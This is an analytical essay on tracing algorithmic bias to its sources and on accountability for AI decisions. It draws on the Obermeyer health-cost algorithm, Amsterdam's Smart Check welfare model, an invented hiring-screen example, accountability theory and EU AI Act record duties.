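A tester with two versions of a CV can show that the hiring screen takes eight points off for a two-year gap, but not where the penalty comes from. The recruiters' labels, the synthetic CVs or a sentence in the system prompt could have caused it, and each would need a different repair. The argument's fourth premise is that nobody can repair a bias at its source without knowing the source.

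### A health algorithm that predicted costs

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest products.

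The researchers worked with a large hospital that used the algorithm and had no contact with its manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. They had the insurance claims that went into the algorithm, the scores that came out, and each patient's later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew what the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict.

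The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

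The algorithm did not use race, and by one test it looked fair. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. This pointed to the cause of the bias, which was that the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, so accurate predictions of cost understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

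To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
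| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's purpose.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined health with costs and left the rest of the training process alone. The excess fell to 7,758:

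(48,772 − 7,758) ÷ 48,772 ≈ 84%

They planned to build better health measures into a future version. The 84% comes from a test on existing data, so it does not measure how many more Black patients later received help.

Researchers have since used the case to test methods for finding faulty labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, for instance, reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. A small hospital could therefore run such a check if it had the alternative labels to compare.

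The case supports the fourth premise, though it required less disclosure from the developer than one might expect. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that outside tests can document a disparity, but that researchers can only guess at the mechanism without the training data, the objective and the method. Researchers could have guessed well in this case, because a 2016 Society of Actuaries report had already judged ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Outsiders still lacked scores and health records for the same patients, but a customer held those, so the manufacturer's cooperation was essential only for changing the product.

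### Noise, bias and variance

The health algorithm predicted its label about equally well for both groups, but other systems make more errors for one group than for another. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) shows how to divide the difference in error rates into three parts. The paper uses "bias" in a narrow statistical sense, unrelated to whether a disparity is justified.

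Suppose the vendor trains its screen a hundred times, each time on a different random sample of CVs. The main prediction for any applicant is the answer that most of the hundred models give. Suppose there is also an ideal predictor that makes the best possible use of everything on the CV.

- Noise is the error that even the ideal predictor makes, because a CV does not settle the outcome.
- Statistical bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the ideal one.
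- Variance is the error that arises when a single model differs from the main prediction because of the particular CVs it learned from.

The average error for a group is the sum of the three, N + B + V. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is therefore

Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, V is a net figure, because a model that differs from the majority is right when the majority is wrong. Suppose the screen wrongly predicts the recruiters' decision for 20% of women and 12% of men.

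| Part | Women | Men | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9% | 6% | 3 points | Better features: further facts about applicants |
| Statistical bias | 4% | 4% | 0 points | Another model, usually a more flexible one |
| Variance | 7% | 2% | 5 points | More data, especially women's CVs |
| Total | 20% | 12% | 8 points | |

With these invented figures, a vendor that paid for a more elaborate model would waste its money. More CVs could remove up to five points of the gap, but the other three would remain until the vendor collected other kinds of information about its applicants.

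Chen and colleagues tried this on census records of 32,561 people, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut that gap by 40%. They estimated that about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data, based on a curve fitted to the errors at different training set sizes. They then looked for the groups that contributed to the gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men, while the rates were much closer in other occupations. This may be because "manager" covers very different jobs, in which case finer job categories would help.

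An outsider could hardly do this analysis, because it requires the training data and repeated retraining. Even the vendor could estimate only the variance with much confidence, because the other two parts depend on the ideal predictor, which, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, nobody usually has. In the income data, one method could only narrow the noise for men to between 10% and 19%.

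The method also assumes the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude biased labels from their study. The method would therefore have found little wrong with the health algorithm's cost predictions.

Adding features to a model, the recommended remedy, can do harm when the label is faulty. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. But a model trained to predict arrests will rate that person as more dangerous if it is given the neighbourhood. Adding the neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. This happens when, after accounting for the model's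 other features, the new feature is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Investigators can't check this from the data alone when the true outcome is missing, so they have to know how the label was produced.

### Replaying the hiring screen

A more direct way to find a cause is to run the system again with one thing changed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with their labels. Suppose the hiring vendor finds a selection-rate ratio of 0.60 across its customers and suspects that the causes are the recruiters' labels and an instruction to favour "continuous experience", which the vendor added to its system prompt last spring.

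The vendor asks a new panel of recruiters to judge the training CVs with the employment dates removed, and retrains the screen on their answers. It also restores the old system prompt. It then tests the screen with neither change, each change alone, and both changes, using the same 1,000 women and 1,000 men. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example has 400 men pass in each of the four tests.

| Label | System prompt | Women who pass | Men who pass | Ratio |
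|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Current | 240 | 400 | 0.60 |
| Corrected | Current | 328 | 400 | 0.82 |
| Original | Old | 264 | 400 | 0.66 |
| Corrected | Old | 360 | 400 | 0.90 |

How much the label contributes depends on the order of the repairs. If the vendor corrects the label first, the ratio rises by 0.22. If it restores the prompt first, correcting the label afterwards adds 0.24. The contributions vary because some women lost points in both ways and reach the cut-off only when the vendor makes both changes. Averaging over the two orders gives

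label: (0.22 + 0.24) ÷ 2 = 0.23

prompt: (0.06 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.07

The two shares add up to 0.30, the whole improvement. This way of dividing credit, the Shapley value from game theory, is a convention, because the data don't determine how to split a joint effect. However the credit is divided, restoring the old prompt alone, a tempting repair because it takes only a minute, leaves the ratio at 0.66.

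Even with both repairs, the ratio is 0.10 short of equality. The remaining gap might be due to the synthetic CVs, a difference in job-relevant qualifications, or chance. A replay can measure the effects of only those changes that somebody thought to try.

The vendor could not run this test without the following records:

- the applications as people submitted them, and each applicant's sex
- each customer's cut-off at the time
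- the training CVs, the original labels, and an account of how recruiters arrived at them
- the exact version of the foundation model, in a form that still runs
- the training code and settings, including the random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices made in training)
- both system prompts, with their dates.

The employers hold the first two items, and the model company controls the foundation model. If the model company has withdrawn that version, the vendor can repeat the test only on a different model, which may have different faults. Without the random seeds, the vendor would get a slightly different screen each time it retrained on the same data, so it should retrain several times with the original labels to see how much the ratio varies by chance.

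### Equal outcomes without a known cause

A critic may object that the haulage firm needs none of this, because it could keep the cut-off of 70 for men and lower the one for women until both groups pass at the same rate. Suresh and Guttag list separate thresholds among the standard ways to adjust a finished model. This works immediately, whatever the cause of the bias, provided the firm knows each applicant's group and the scores still rank people sensibly within each group.

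The hiring screen fails the second condition. Suppose equal rates require a cut-off of 63 for women. A woman with no gap who scores 64 now passes. The firm still rejects a woman who scores 62 but would have scored 70 without her two-year gap. The lower cut-off doesn't help a man with the same gap. The selection-rate ratio is now 1, but the screen still rejects people because of gaps in their CVs and lets others through in their place.

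Chen and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the noise differs between two groups, equalising their error rates requires new information or added statistical bias or variance. Adding bias or variance often means predicting less accurately than necessary for some people. Chen and colleagues consider it ethically unjustifiable to randomise some predictions in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

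Developers can also adjust the training data without finding the cause. In reweighting, each example counts for more or less according to the formula

weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) ÷ share of that group with that outcome

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a dataset and 13.5% of its members have an illness, compared with 10% of everyone else. The illness affects 10.7% of people overall, so each ill member of the minority gets a weight of

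(0.20 × 0.107) ÷ (0.20 × 0.135) ≈ 0.79

and counts as about four-fifths of a case. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated this situation, among others. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more ill people in the minority, roughly 82 more per 10,000 of its members. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have noticed nothing.

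The simulated labels were accurate. If doctors had instead failed to record many cases in a minority group, the group would look healthier than it is, and reweighting could partly correct the error. Reweighting therefore helps or harms depending on why the groups differ in the data, which is hard to know without investigating.

Using two cut-offs also carries a legal risk. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, observe that equalising outcomes can often require a decision-maker to treat very similar people differently because of their group, which the law sometimes prohibits. A firm with a separate cut-off for each group does this openly. If the vendor's labels were corrected instead, the firm could apply one rule to everyone.

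A repair made by one deployer also helps only that deployer's applicants, so every other customer would have to discover the disparity for itself. The health algorithm gives some evidence that people downstream may correct little of a bias. Doctors could use their own judgement about which patients to enrol, and 19.2% of those who joined the programme were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

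Still, the premise is too strong as worded. The medical researcher in Suresh and Guttag's example, whose model missed heart attacks in women, could have repaired the bias at its source by adding more women's records on a hunch, and learned the cause only afterwards. But a lucky guess like this is useful mainly to people who can change the data and retrain the model, so it does little for an applicant or a regulator outside the company.

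### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had far more information about its system than most deployers have, and shared much of it, but its attempt to repair the system's bias failed. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate further. Investigations are unpleasant because officials can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of them found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to avoid bias in choosing them.

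Amsterdam built its welfare fraud algorithm with a type of model whose workings people can read. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. The city consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and advocates, and later listed the system in a public register. It gave journalists the documents and code they asked for. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city also ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data and gave them the totals.

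To measure fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. In the first test, this was 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, showed a bias against Dutch applicants instead, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. The city preferred the first measure because it reflected the burden of needless investigations.

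The city then reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose past investigations had found a problem and more to those whose investigations had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. In 2023, the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each point, according to Lighthouse Reports and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

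| Who or what chose | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, a gap the city had not checked for. Reweighting by nationality had widened it.

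Accounts of the pilot's other results differ. The city reported in its project summary on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. The journalists published their figures and the summary gives none, so their account is the stronger evidence on performance. The city's caution about bias is reasonable, since chance could explain some of the differences in a pilot of this size.

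In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city returned applications to the caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals.

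Openness helped the city and the journalists see that the repair had failed, and it probably made the failure harder to ignore, but it did not show why the bias had reversed. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants, so the model's threshold was probably too low. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the flags fell on different groups than before.

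The city had also not established why the first model was harder on migrants. The model does not appear to have copied the caseworkers, because their errors went the other way. Reweighting changed the result but did not test any explanation. Repeating the work later would also have been difficult, because the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. Smart Check was therefore open to inspection but not fully traceable. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, now marks it as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

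Some critics thought no repair would suffice. The council of benefit recipients objected that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better information about the cause of the bias would not have answered that objection. The council's advice led the city to drop some variables, such as age, but not to abandon the pilot.

### Correcting the system and compensating people

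The health algorithm's new label could direct help to future patients, but it would not help those already passed over because of their old scores. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from an AI system. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Retraining the hiring screen on better labels prevents further harm but does not give the rejected woman an interview or compensate her for the wages she may have lost.

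Switching off a biased algorithm can leave a great deal of harm to repair, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. Over six years, nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of fraud under a national system that used an algorithm to build risk profiles. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty.

Correcting the screen and compensating applicants also require different records. To correct the screen, the vendor must know about its labels and its prompt, while compensation requires knowing who the applicants were, what happened to them and what would have happened without the faults. The haulage firm's decision log records who applied and what happened to them, and applicants can be paid before anyone has found the cause. It is harder to establish what would have happened without the faults. In the replay, 360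 women pass instead of 240, so the faults kept 120 women out of the next round. If one in ten applicants who pass gets a job, about twelve of those women lost a job, and no record could show which ones.

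## What accountability requires and how much of it depends on information

Women who lost jobs because of the hiring screen may want money, but they may also want someone to explain what happened and someone else to judge whether it was acceptable. The argument's fifth premise, which concerns the explanation and the judgement, is that nobody can hold an actor to account for a choice unless someone can establish that the choice was made and that the actor made it.

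### The steps of accountability

Most writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from Bovens, a political scientist who was studying whether European Union institutions answered to anyone. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

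The consequences need only be possible, so a regulator that investigates the haulage firm and clears it has still held the firm to account. A firm that publishes a report when it chooses, and faces no possible consequences for its contents, has not given an account in Bovens's sense. Consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity, or come from someone other than the forum. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone, but a parliament that reads their reports can put pressure on a minister.

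The table divides the relationship into five steps and applies them to the hiring screen.

| Step | Information it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the actor | Which companies contributed to the screen, and which of them made the choice in question | A rule about who must answer |
| Inform | What that company did and why, such as the vendor's reason for using recruiters' decisions as labels | A duty to tell this forum |
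| Question | Independent evidence to check the answers against, such as paired CVs or another company's log | A right to ask, and the skill to ask well |
| Judge | What the choice led to, what the company knew at the time, and what else it could have done | A standard of conduct |
| Face consequences | Who lost what, if the consequence is compensation | The power to impose it |

How much a forum must know also depends on whom it holds accountable. Bovens describes four ways to assign responsibility when many people in a large organisation contributed to a result. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make its head answer for everything, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person for their own part. He considers judging individuals the fairest, but a forum would then have to find out who at the vendor chose the labels and what that person knew. An applicant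 who complains about the vendor as a company does not need to know either.

She still has to know that the vendor is at fault, not the data company or the model company. A legislature could spare her this by making the deployer, here the haulage firm, answer for the whole chain, as a minister answers for a department. But a minister who has to face parliament can first order civil servants to explain themselves, while the haulage firm can demand only what its contract with the vendor provides.

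A company may also have to account to several forums that judge it by different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The vendor's customers want to know whether the screen picks good staff, while a court wants to know whether it breaks the law. A file that satisfies the customers may therefore contain little that helps the court.

### Responsibility, answerability, liability and transparency

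People often use "accountability" for things that are only parts of it or that accompany it. The recruiters whose decisions became labels share *responsibility* for the penalty on employment gaps because they helped cause it, but nobody is likely to question them about it. *Answerability* is the duty to give reasons on request. If the vendor's support staff must reply to every complaint, the vendor is answerable, but it is not accountable unless it can face consequences for a bad answer.

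*Liability* is the duty to pay for harm. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who compensate victims. The haulage firm's insurer might have to pay for an applicant's loss, although it did nothing to cause the loss and has no conduct to explain. *Transparency* makes information available without requiring anyone to examine it. Bovens therefore calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability, but not a form of it.

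The fifth premise is about accountability in the full sense, which involves more than liability. A victim can receive money without any inquiry into causes, which shows that liability doesn't always require one. Whether such compensation is good enough is a separate question.

### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm done through computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revised them for machine learning. Each barrier gives at least one company behind the hiring screen a way to avoid answering for it.

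The first barrier is the problem of *many hands*. Machine learning makes it worse because developers can reuse entire trained models, each the work of many people. The model company can say that it never designed its model for hiring, the vendor can say that its labels came from decisions made by its customers' recruiters, and the haulage firm can say that it relied on the score it bought. All three statements may be true. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, and records of each stage would do much to solve it. But records would not settle who ought to have checked that a general model suited a particular use. The model company may be partly to blame if it described the intended uses vaguely.

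The second barrier is *bugs*. Programmers in the 1990s could present errors as a natural hazard of software for which nobody was at fault. Machine learning developers can make this excuse more plausibly, because every statistical model makes some errors. Suppose the vendor promises that the screen will wrongly reject no more than 10% of applicants. In a test on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it wrongly rejects 140 women and 60 men, which is 10% overall. The vendor could tell each of the 140 women that her result was within the normal margin of error. Error rates by group would expose the disparity, and a record of who accepted the 10% limit would show that somebody chose it.

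What counts as unavoidable can change. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed unfair discrimination as an inherent property of statistical models. Instead, many came to expect developers to look for it and correct it. Changing professional standards contributed to this at least as much as any new disclosure did.

People also use *the computer as scapegoat*. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting, since the bullet causes the injury but intends nothing. When journalists reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, its maker Northpointe pointed to the mathematical conflict between measures of fairness, and to one measure that showed no bias. The haulage firm could do the same more crudely by writing that "the system" rejected the applicant. A good reply would be to cite the log entry for the higher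 cut-off, which names the recruitment manager.

Explaining a decision can make scapegoating easier. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that a program that gives reasons looks like an agent that can take the blame. They also argue that explanations can give the people judged a false impression of control, so that observers blame them too. An applicant who learns that her two-year gap lowered her score by eight points might conclude that the program dislikes gaps, or that she should not have stayed at home with her child. In either case, she would overlook the vendor, which chose the labels. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm whether or not the systems gave explanations, so the claim that explanations increase the blame rests more on argument than on direct tests.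 An explanation that also named the company responsible for the penalty would avoid much of the problem.

Information helps least with *ownership without liability*, where technology companies claim strong property rights in their products but use contracts to refuse liability for what the products do. The vendor might withhold its screen from auditors as a trade secret and use its contract to make customers responsible for any unlawful result. Even if it then published all its records and they showed that its labels caused the penalty, the contract would still protect it from its customers' claims. Removing that protection would require changing the contract or the law.

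### Deciding what to record

Reviewability is a proposal for choosing which records to keep for later investigations. It treats automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts that begins before a decision and continues after it. Its proponents argue that explanations of a model often omit much of what a regulator needs to judge whether the whole process was lawful. They would divide the process into technical and organisational elements and choose records for each that suit the context.

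For the hiring screen, such records would start with why the haulage firm bought it and what the firm checked beforehand. They would also cover the vendor's labels and tests, whether a recruiter ever looked at a rejected CV, whether that recruiter had the authority to overrule the score, and what happened to complaints. An explanation of the score of 66 would not include the facts about the recruiter.

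*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* gives an invented medical example in which such facts could determine who is held accountable. A health system uses a program to draft notes and follow-up plans after patients' visits, and expects doctors to check every draft. Months later, its safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results have waited too long for follow-up. Investigators would need to know which version of the program and which prompts were in use at each visit, and how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged. If doctors nearly always did, the health system would have to explain its own supervision as well as the vendor's model.

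Reviewability requires less than full disclosure at every stage, because records that no reviewer would need can be left out. Predicting what reviewers will need is difficult, and companies that expect to be reviewed should probably not do it alone.

### Theories of how openness and accountability relate

Reviewable records are useful only if someone reviews them, and scholars of government disagree about how often openness leads to review. Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, questions the assumption that openness alone is enough. He observes that transparency works through shame, and that "the shameless may not be vulnerable to public exposure". He distinguishes clear transparency, which gives reliable information about what an institution does and who is responsible, from opaque transparency, which is nominal or unreliable. He also distinguishes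 soft accountability, in which institutions must answer for their actions, from hard accountability, which adds sanctions and compensation.

By these definitions, a vendor's web page stating that its screen "passed a fairness test" is opaque. A datasheet that named the source of the labels and the person who approved them would be clear, and a regulator could use it for a soft form of accountability. It could not produce the hard form by itself, because even a detailed datasheet gives no one the power to fine the vendor.

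In 2010 Christopher Hood, a scholar of government, described three possible relations between transparency and accountability, which Ferry, Eckersley and Zakaria set out and apply in *Accountability and transparency in English local government*. The two may be "Siamese twins" that nobody can really tell apart, "matching parts" that are separate but both necessary for good government, or an "awkward couple", as when an organisation publishes masses of poor data that its readers cannot use. The claim that transparency is a precondition for accountability fits the "matching parts" view.

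Hood linked these relations to different views of who should receive an account. People who think accounts are owed to a higher authority tend to favour access for those who need to know, while those who think accounts are owed to the community tend to favour general openness. Some of the dispute over AI records comes from the same disagreement. A regulator could examine the vendor's labels in confidence, but an account to the public would require the vendor to publish them.

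Ferry and colleagues examined the UK government's decision to abolish the Audit Commission, a forum that had audited English councils and overseen a national system for assessing their performance. Councils instead had to publish datasets online, which ministers hoped "armchair auditors" would examine. Official checks on whether councils kept to their budgets continued, but the assessment of how well they ran their services now depended largely on whoever chose to read the data. Ferry and colleagues argue that this could reduce accountability, because published data may be hard to understand or of poor quality. They worked from policy documents and theory and did not measure whether services got worse. *Accountability and Transparency*, a reply to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, supports his similar complaint that the US government relied on transparency instead of regulation.

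More basically, seeing a system may not be enough to understand it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as an ideal, including that it can be disconnected from power and can privilege seeing over understanding. They report that when Google's photo app gave pictures of Black people a grossly insulting label, engineers with complete access to the system could not say exactly where the fault lay. When a system changes constantly, any single disclosure also describes it only at one moment. Ananny and Crawford conclude that looking inside is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", and that people should look *across* a system at the connections between its software, its users and the institutions around it.

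This is a good argument against treating publication of a model's code as enough. It is a weaker argument against records of the whole process, because an outsider looking across the hiring screen still needs to know who supplied the labels, who set the cut-off and what the recruiters did with the scores. That information is more about organisations than about code.

### A sealed system whose owner pays

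Two invented cases help to separate what information contributes from what power contributes. Suppose the haulage firm owns its copy of the hiring screen, and a law forbids anyone to look inside it. In exchange, the firm pays £3,000 for every hundredth by which its selection-rate ratio for women falls below 1, whatever the cause. The vendor's tests gave a ratio of 0.60, and if the firm's results are the same, it owes

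40 × £3,000 = £120,000

a year, which goes to the women it rejected.

Few elements of accountability are present. The rule names the owner as the actor, and there are consequences, but nobody explains or justifies any conduct. Questions can only be about the count, and the only judgement is that the ratio is too low.

A supporter of strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault, might reply that the women are better off with the money than with an explanation. Cooper and colleagues consider strict liability sound policy when it falls on whoever can best prevent the harm, because it gives that party a strong reason to take care and shifts the cost of "bad luck" away from the victims. Without the artificial seal, the firm could also press its vendor to look for the cause, or switch to a screen with a better ratio. Either step would reduce the harm without any disclosure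 to applicants or the public.

But someone still has to prove the disparity, which requires knowing how many women and men applied and how many of each passed. Only the firm has those numbers, and an employer with a hundred applicants may have too few to distinguish bias from chance. The software can therefore remain under seal, but the results must be disclosed.

The rule would also charge the firm for disparities that are not biases. For example, the licence requirement for lorry drivers produced a ratio of 0.50 and would cost the firm £150,000. A fairer rule would let the firm avoid payment by showing that the job justified the requirement. But the firm would then have to disclose the requirement and its purpose, so part of the seal would be lifted.

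Dividing the cost among suppliers takes more inside knowledge than compensating the women does. If the companies use the shares from the vendor's replay, the bill divides as follows.

| Cause | Share of the gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.23 | £69,000 |
| System prompt | 0.07 | £21,000 |
| Unexplained | 0.10 | £30,000 |

The vendor wrote the prompt, but the labels began as other companies' recruiting decisions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the main responsibility staying with the regulated organisation that uses the system. The recruiters contributed to the fault but probably did not know that their decisions would become labels. The vendor knew this and had control. On this test the vendor should probably bear £90,000, leaving the firm with the unexplained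 £30,000. This division depends on the replay, which nobody could run on a sealed screen.

The companies could avoid the inquiry by agreeing on fixed shares in advance, say half each. This would be cheap, but it would weaken the incentive to make repairs. Correcting the labels alone would raise the ratio from 0.60 to 0.82 and cut the bill by £66,000, of which the vendor would save £33,000. If the correction cost £50,000 and the firm were its only customer, the vendor would not make it, even though the two companies together would gain. With twenty customers, the vendor would gain from the correction even on half shares, so the loss from fixed shares depends on how many customers the vendor has.

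### A documented system that nobody may question

Now suppose that the vendor and the firm publish accurate records of everything, including the labels, prompts, tests and log of cut-offs, but no court, regulator or contract entitles anyone to question either company about them or impose a penalty. The table compares this case with the sealed screen.

| Step | Sealed, and the owner pays | Documented, and nobody may question the owner |
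|---|---|---|
| Identify the actor | Yes, by rule | Yes, from the records |
| Inform | Only the counts of applicants and selections | Fully, but to nobody in particular |
| Question | Only about the counts | No right to ask |
| Judge | Only whether there is a disparity | No official judgement, though readers can form opinions |
| Face consequences | Yes | Only if publicity does damage |

The rejected applicant could learn from the log that she would have passed under the trial cut-off, but she could do nothing with this knowledge except tell other people.

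Still, telling other people sometimes works. Bovens counts journalists as possible forums and publicity as a possible consequence, so an unofficial form of accountability could develop. Commercial pressure might also help, if employers stopped buying a screen with a bad record. Both depend on readers who understand the material and care about it, and *Transparent to whom* even concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. The company must also have something to lose. Elected politicians were in charge of Amsterdam's welfare project and journalists examined it, but few people will ever read about a haulage firm's dispatch office.

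One advantage of having records without a forum, rather than a forum without records, is that a forum can be added later. If a legislature gave a tribunal power over hiring software, the tribunal could immediately examine the documented screen's past decisions. It could require the owner of the sealed screen to explain that screen's future decisions, but it might be unable to recover the reasons for past ones.

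### How far the premise holds

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen's description of accountability as involving "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". On that understanding, the fifth premise is nearly true by definition. No forum can judge the vendor's reasons for choosing its labels if nobody can discover that the vendor chose them. The sealed screen is not a counterexample, because its owner pays without answering for any choice.

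However, the premise is much less restrictive than it sounds, because a forum can decide which choice to examine. Even if nobody can establish why the screen marks down employment gaps, a regulator can still ask the haulage firm why it let a program reject people when it had never asked what the labels were or compared the results for women and men. The purchase contract and the decision log are enough to establish that choice, which the firm made on its own.

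Some firms would have a reasonable answer. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains, legal responsibility for a machine that fails usually depends on which risks its user could foresee and what precautions the user took. A firm that asked about the labels and received a false reply has taken a precaution. Even when the firm has no good answer, holding it to account for careless buying leaves the vendor's choice of labels and the rejections at every other company that uses the screen unexamined.

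## Legal duties to keep and share records, and how they are used

A court or regulator can examine the vendor's choice of labels only if the vendor recorded it and the law lets someone ask for the record. The table lists the main ways to demand records about a hiring screen or about AI systems more generally in the EU and the United States.

| Mechanism | Who may ask | Record needed | Possible consequence |
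|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National supervisory authorities, and equality bodies through them | Technical documentation, logs | Fines, correction or withdrawal of the system |
| EU AI Act, supplier agreements | The company that builds the high-risk system | The supplier's technical information | Fines |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Documentation of the model, access to the model | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
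| EU rights to an explanation | The person affected | How the decision came about | A complaint or a lawsuit |
| EU product liability | An injured person, through a court | Evidence about the defect | Compensation, and a presumption of defect if the defendant withholds evidence |
| US discrimination lawsuits | Applicants, through a court | Applicant data, bias tests, workforce reports | Damages, orders to change |
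| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The attorney general and the person affected | Developer's documentation, notices, explanations | State enforcement, human review |

### One hiring screen under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets heavy duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, uses hiring to show why the law is needed, explaining that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision and so cannot easily tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone. If the haulage firm and its vendor operated in the EU, the vendor would be the screen's "provider" and the firm its "deployer".

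Article 10 of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the vendor to manage its design choices, the origin of its data, the labelling, and its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A vendor that took this seriously would have to consider whether an invitation to interview is a good measure of suitability for the job. The vendor must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against any it finds.

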